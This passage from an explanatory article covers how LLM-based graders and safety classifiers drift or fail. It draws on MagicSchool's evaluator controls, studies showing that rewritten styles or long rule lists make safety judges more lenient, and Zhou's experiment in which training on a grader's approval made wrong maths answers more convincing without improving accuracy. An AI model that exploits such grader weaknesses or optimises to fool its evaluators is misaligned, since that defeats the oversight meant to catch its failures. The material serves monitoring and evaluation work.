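Suppose the classifier's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% while 10% of responses are still bad. Out of 1,000 responses, it now flags 40 bad ones and 45 good ones, or 8.5% of the total. With the old sensitivity, the correction gives (0.085 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 4.7%. The team would conclude that bad responses had fallen by about half, even though the system being graded had not changed. The raw flag rate fell by 4 percentage points, and the corrected rate by 5.3.

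Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains this amplification. The correction divides by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so it also divides any error from outdated figures by J. Here J is 0.75 and the error grows by a third. If J were 0.3, the error would more than triple.

Fiedler studied differences between graded systems instead of changes over time, but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a grader based on Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. On these questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both models could rank the worse model first with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on corrected comparisons. A team guarding against drift would also have to remeasure J over time.

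The Immensa case shows that old validation figures may be little help in correcting later results. The August comparison found perfect sensitivity and specificity, so the correction would have left the reported 2.2% unchanged if it had used those figures.

The correction occasionally gives an impossible answer. If the classifier in the example flagged only 3% of responses, the estimated share of bad ones would be −2.7%. With a large sample, a negative estimate means that the classifier's error rates have changed.

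The team can correct the live flag rate without old error rates by having people label a random sample of current responses. It subtracts the classifier's flag rate on that sample from the human rate and adds the difference to the live flag rate. If people mark 40 of 400 responses as bad and the classifier flags 34, the team adds 1.5 percentage points, which corrects a live flag rate of 8.5% to 10%.

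### A safety classifier that flags less

A classifier can become less sensitive in the way Immensa's test did. Many classifiers produce a probability that a response is harmful, and the safety team sets a threshold above which the response counts as a failure. If a new version gives lower probabilities and the team keeps the old threshold, more harmful responses will pass. The flag rate will then fall, which the team could easily welcome because it hopes to see the same change after improving its system.

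Comparing the first classifier's flags with a second classifier's on the same responses can distinguish the two explanations, as comparing two graders' pass rates can. In this example, the second classifier flags 70% of bad responses and clears 95% of good ones, and its errors are independent of the first classifier's.

| Per 1,000 responses | Starting point | System improves | First classifier less sensitive |
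|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 100 | 47 | 100 |
| Flags from the first classifier | 125 | 85 | 85 |
| Flags from the second classifier | 115 | 81 | 115 |
| Responses flagged only by the second | 57 | 52 | 85 |
| Bad responses among those | 14 | 7 | 42 |

The first classifier flags 85 responses in both of the last two columns. The second classifier flags fewer responses only if the system has improved. If it still flags 115, and the number flagged only by the second classifier rises from 57 to 85, the first classifier has probably become less sensitive.

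The number of these disagreements is a better guide than their share of the second classifier's flags. Initially, the first classifier clears 49% of the responses that the second one flags. That share rises to 74% when the first classifier becomes less sensitive, but it also rises to 64% when the system improves, because a higher proportion of the second classifier's flags are then false. The same effect made rapid tests look unreliable in schools in March 2021.

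A second method can reveal faults in the first even if it is less sensitive. In a Liverpool trial that Bird describes, rapid tests detected only 28 of 70 infections that PCR found in people without symptoms. Rapid tests still exposed the fault in Wolverhampton because they rarely gave false positives and did not depend on the laboratory. Officials mistakenly assumed that the less sensitive test was wrong whenever the two disagreed.

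People can read a sample of the disagreements to find out which classifier is right. Among 50 responses that only the second classifier flagged, they should find about 12 bad ones at the starting point, 6 if the system has improved, and 25 if the first classifier has become less sensitive. UKHSA's equivalent check was to send samples to another laboratory, but by September 30 it had results from these checks for only two of Immensa's negatives.

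Real classifiers share many errors, so the contrast will usually be weaker than in the table. A team should therefore choose a second classifier with a different model, prompt and threshold, and have people check some responses that both classifiers cleared.

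## Safety evaluators that look for rare failures

A low flag rate is weak evidence of safety when failures are rare. If one response in 10,000 is dangerous, a working safety grader and a broken one will both flag almost nothing. A team can tell them apart only by giving the grader failures it should catch.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes quality control for 21 graders at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools for schools reach millions of teachers. Each grader, which the company calls an evaluator, looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a pupil's distress, praising excessively or breaking off a reply. The graders score test prompts and samples of live traffic, and analysts read the flags to decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system moderates conversations in real time.

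False alarms were taking up most of the analysts' attention. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from a six-month period and disagreed with 94% of them. In one incident, a provider upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy grader, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Analysts spent time establishing that the product was not at fault.

### Positive and negative controls

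Laboratories that test for something, such as a virus, use two kinds of control. A negative control does not contain the virus, so a positive result suggests contamination or an oversensitive test. A positive control does contain it, so a negative result suggests that the test has stopped working.

MagicSchool built a rough equivalent of each. Its negative controls are a benchmark of 2,482 difficult but mostly acceptable cases covering 12 products. Language models helped write the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them. Nobody labelled the cases individually, and a few of the responses are faulty, so the benchmark measures how often a grader flags responses rather than how often its flags are wrong.

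The positive controls are 570 invented cases of egregious failure, 12 to 79 per grader. In one, a pupil mentions self-harm in the middle of an essay and the AI comments only on the essay. People reviewed every case to confirm that the failure was unmistakable.

Rescoring the benchmark can show that a grader has become too strict, but detecting one that has become too lenient requires the positive controls. After the factual accuracy upgrade, rescoring the benchmark would probably have produced a jump in flags, which would have pointed to the grader as the cause. In their final form, however, eight of the 21 graders flagged none of the benchmark's cases, and a grader that passed everything would get the same result.

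### Three changes to the graders

The team now runs some graders up to five times on each response and flags the response only if every run fails it. Because the process stops once a run passes the response, most responses still need only about one call. The team also chose each grader's model separately, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and teaching quality and GPT-5.4 for structure and mathematics.

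The last change softened the rubrics so that only clear, material failures count. Under the old sycophancy rubric, a response could fail for three phrases of praise in a short span, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections. A response now fails only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise is obvious on a careful first reading and crowds out the teaching.

| | Before | After |
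|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision (share of flags that were correct) | 0.6% | 49% |
| Egregious failures caught by the weakest grader | 73% | 100% |

Confirmed false flags fell by 99%, and all 21 graders caught every egregious case written for them. The rise in confirmed failures from 24 to 43 is less certain, because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier flags but checked all the later ones by hand. The team also tuned and measured the graders on the same benchmark.

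Overall precision was 49%, but it varied widely between graders. Two that look for malformed and cut-off responses raised 30 flags, all correct. The other 19 graders raised 58 flags, and only 13 (22%) were correct. If real failures were a tenth as common and the number of false flags stayed the same, overall precision would drop to about 9%. Ordinary traffic is less tricky than the benchmark, though, so false flags may be rarer too.

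Rohlfs and colleagues did not measure the effect of each change separately, but they think the new rubrics contributed most. In an early trial on three graders, requiring three failed runs instead of one reduced flags by about 40%. If each flagged case had had a 50% chance of failing each extra run, the two extra runs would have removed 75% of the flags. Many flags were therefore repeatable, and more runs would not have removed them.

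Requiring unanimity also makes a grader less sensitive to subtle failures. If each run has an independent 99% chance of catching a severe failure, all five runs catch it 95% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of catching a subtler one, all five catch it only 33% of the time. MagicSchool accepts this lower sensitivity because its graders only inform product decisions, and it records split verdicts in a lower-priority list. Rohlfs and colleagues advise against using the unanimity rule for real-time moderation.

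### What catching every case proves

Suppose a grader misses a share p of severe failures. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this rate is close to 3/n.

| Cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | 3/n |
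|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 79 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A MagicSchool grader with a perfect record on 12 cases could still miss more than a fifth of similar failures. For student safety, which has 79 cases, the upper limit on the miss rate is just under 4%. Rohlfs and colleagues report slightly higher limits, 26.5% and 4.6%, because they use a two-sided interval. Pooling all 570 cases would give a limit of 0.5%, but only for the average across graders, and one weak grader could have a much higher miss rate.

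These limits apply only if the team did not use the cases to choose the grader, but MagicSchool used them for that purpose. If every candidate version of a grader misses 10% of severe failures, each version has a 28% chance of catching all 12 cases. If the team tries five versions and their results are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one catches all 12. The team could avoid this problem by testing the chosen grader on a second set of cases kept back until after the choice.

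The limits also apply only to failures like those in the set, and MagicSchool deliberately kept its set easy by dropping borderline cases. For most graders, it also dropped the cases a grader is most likely to miss, those on which people and language models disagreed. Immensa's pre-launch check may have had the same weakness.

A grader team can add weaker positive controls for the same reason that laboratories place a control near the concentration at which doctors make decisions. Suppose the team adds 50 moderate failures and the grader usually catches 35 of them. If the grader's sensitivity to them fell from 70% to 40%, it would catch about 20. That drop is more than four times the standard deviation of the number caught, yet the grader might still catch every egregious case.

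The egregious set makes the rule for detecting drift simple, because any miss is a reason to investigate. If a grader began to miss 10% of severe failures, a run of 12 cases would include at least one miss 72% of the time, and a run of 79 cases would almost always include one.

### New rules that loosen old ones

Some graders check a response against a list of rules all at once, and a longer list can change how they apply each rule. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this with six models and 500 conversations. They used 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each model checked a conversation against each rule in a separate request, then against all 57 in a single request. The researchers repeated every request five times.

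Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when all the rules were checked in a single request rather than one at a time. Almost all the changes were towards leniency. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation of a rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but not when given the full list. Liao and colleagues give another example on the project's website, in which an assistant told a tipsy passenger to take over from a driver who was drunker. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B flagged this only when given the relevant rule by itself.

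Many of the largest changes involved rules about style, such as being concise. But the models also became more lenient on some of OpenAI's highest-ranking rules, including one about preventing imminent harm.

Liao and colleagues also counted how often a model's overall verdict contradicted its separate verdicts. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of the increase is probably due to the larger number of separate requests. If each request had a 1% chance of wrongly finding a violation, 57 requests would produce at least one false violation in 44% of harmless conversations. The rule-by-rule comparison avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of leniency. Neither comparison shows which verdict was correct, because the study had no human labels for the rules and one rule should sometimes soften another.

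The remedies had mixed results. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three models more consistent and two less consistent. Ranking the rules by importance also helped three models and harmed two. Training was more effective. When Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B to make its overall verdicts match its verdicts on individual rules, contradictions fell from 71% to 38% of conversations. They also had a program rewrite the rules with explicit priorities and exemptions, without changing the grader. The two best rewrites removed the contradiction in 18% and 21% of new conversations and introduced one in 4%.

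Judging each rule in its own request avoids the problem but costs more. MagicSchool now prefers to build a separate grader for each instruction that matters most, after trying five general graders that checked responses against long lists of instructions. Even the best versions of these flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of the benchmark, compared with a median of 0.04% for its 21 specialised graders.

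A team that keeps all its rules in one prompt should rescore the positive controls for every old rule whenever it adds one. Ten rules with 30 cases each would require 300 scorings, which would cost about 47 cents at the price in Yitao Li's experiment. The new rule also needs its own positive controls, because a grader may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with their existing one.

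### Responses in a new style or from a new source

A grader can also miss more failures even when neither it nor its rules have changed. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them unsafe, in three ordinary styles. A person labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time. The table shows each grader's false negative rate, the share of unsafe responses it passed, for the original text and for the style that was hardest for the graders overall.

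| Grader | Original responses | Rewritten responses |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

The rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 unsafe responses, and WildGuard's increase is from one miss to six. Even so, a change like the HarmBench classifier's would be serious on live traffic. If a product that produced 100 unsafe responses a day adopted the new style, the classifier would catch 64 of them instead of 88, and control items in the old style would not reveal the loss.

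The effect of tone alone is usually small. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed only the text around 600 responses, then compared how often each grader's verdicts changed with how often they changed on identical input. Changes of tone that added no new claim reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, several times the rates on identical input. For the other language-model graders, the figure was at most 0.6%. Some additions that made a new claim had much larger effects. For the worst of these, a shorter prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to grade only the harmful content cut its error rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

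Graders also have different blind spots. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safety graders on 37,660 Chinese-language records. Some changes to the form of a request carried over into the response and made all seven graders catch fewer unsafe responses. No grader had both the highest sensitivity and the fewest false alarms.

Evidence on whether a grader's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses is harder to interpret. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,642 human labels, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified about 45% of one group of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the corresponding group from a larger Gemma model. Half of the responses were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. But people labelled only responses that another grader had flagged, so the sample contained few obvious refusals and can't be used to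 estimate the false negative rate on ordinary traffic.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of a set of attacks on AI agents, which it was not designed to detect. A team that adds tools to a chatbot may therefore need a different grader as well as new control items.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its group of graders passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark compares every system with a fixed reference, which should cancel some of this error, but its documentation warns that the error may differ between systems. One suspected cause is that graders favour their own model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, looked for this bias and found no strong sign of it.

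### Training against the grader

Unlike a patient's blood in an analyser, an AI system can adapt to its grader, because developers often train the system on the grader's scores or use the scores to choose between versions. If some wrong answers get high scores, the system may learn to produce more of them.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) measured this with school maths problems. A small Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each problem and judged them. Training taught the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou hid the correct solutions from the model and the grader and used them only to measure true accuracy.

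After two rounds of training, the grader passed 94% of answers, up from 72%, but true accuracy was still about 20%. The wrong answers had become more convincing. Zhou gave wrong answers from each round to an unchanged copy of the original grader, which accepted 65% of those from the first round and 89% of those from the second. Neither length nor formatting explained the change, because the newly convincing answers were shorter on average and neatly set out, with faulty arithmetic.

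When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the grader's approval, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Training on the grader's approval therefore caused the inflation.

The possible size of the effect depends on how often the system is wrong. If a is the true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

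pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap is largest when the grader accepts everything, and it can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, so the gap could reach about 80 points, and it reached 74. With reasoning allowed, accuracy on a related set of problems was 84% and the gap was only 8.6 points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, scores became inflated in only three of five runs.

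A second grader gives only partial protection. Llama and Gemma graders that were not used in the training also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers afterward. Llama's rate rose from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. A team comparing their pass rates could mistake the shared increase for confirmation that the system had improved.

Choosing outputs by score can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let the grader pick one. The gap between the grader's pass rate and the true one grew from 20 points with a single program to 59 points with the grader's pick. The share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A team that tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score runs a similar risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated process for improving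 an AI agent in which the score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the agent's wording changed to suit the grader, with no real gain in quality.

### Why fixed controls miss the problem

Frozen control items would have missed the change in Zhou's experiment, as they would have with Jiapeng Li's coding graders. If the items had been wrong answers from the first round, the unchanged grader would have accepted about 65% of them both before and after the training. But the share of current wrong answers it accepted rose to 89%, so the controls would no longer have been commutable with live responses.

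Yitao Li's monitor would not have raised an alarm either, because the grader was stable and the scores were rising. Tests of whether an API still serves the same model would also have passed.

The remedy is again for people to label a fresh random sample of current responses. In a case like Zhou's, people checking 200 answers would find about 40 correct, while the grader would pass about 188. With 200 labels, even the 8.6-point gap in the easier setting would be about four times its sampling standard deviation, if the grader rarely rejected correct answers.

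The team has to keep these labels out of training and out of any process that selects prompts or versions, or the labelled sample becomes another target for optimisation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a grader that developers tuned on ten labelled cases, which then matched those ten instead of human judgement in general. Labellers should also have reference answers or software tests where possible, because models can learn to mislead human evaluators too. Zhou cites research by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback had this effect.

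For questions with a single correct answer, a better grading procedure can prevent much of the problem. Zhou required the grader to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging. The grader then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. The procedure works only if the grader can answer the question itself, and the smallest grader in the coding experiment did worse with it. Zhou leaves open how to apply the method to essays, advice and other open-ended responses.

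Fresh labels can also help repair a grader, though the gains may be small. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a method for updating safety classifiers. The method used 300 new labels for each of up to four attempts, and another 300 to check the result. It accepted a repair in 79 of 100 trials, but the median change in sensitivity on separate data was 1.4 percentage points, less than the uncertainty of a single measurement.

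Random samples are much less useful for rare failures. If people read 400 responses that a safety grader has passed and find nothing wrong, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the share of missed failures. A product with 10,000 responses a day could still have 75 missed failures daily. MagicSchool stopped adding random live cases to its benchmark partly because they contained too few real failures to be informative.

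A safety team can find more failures per label by concentrating on sensitive topics, responses that users complained about, and responses that only a second grader flagged. It should still label a smaller random sample, since a targeted search covers only the problems that someone thought to look for. Confirmed failures from either sample can become new positive controls.
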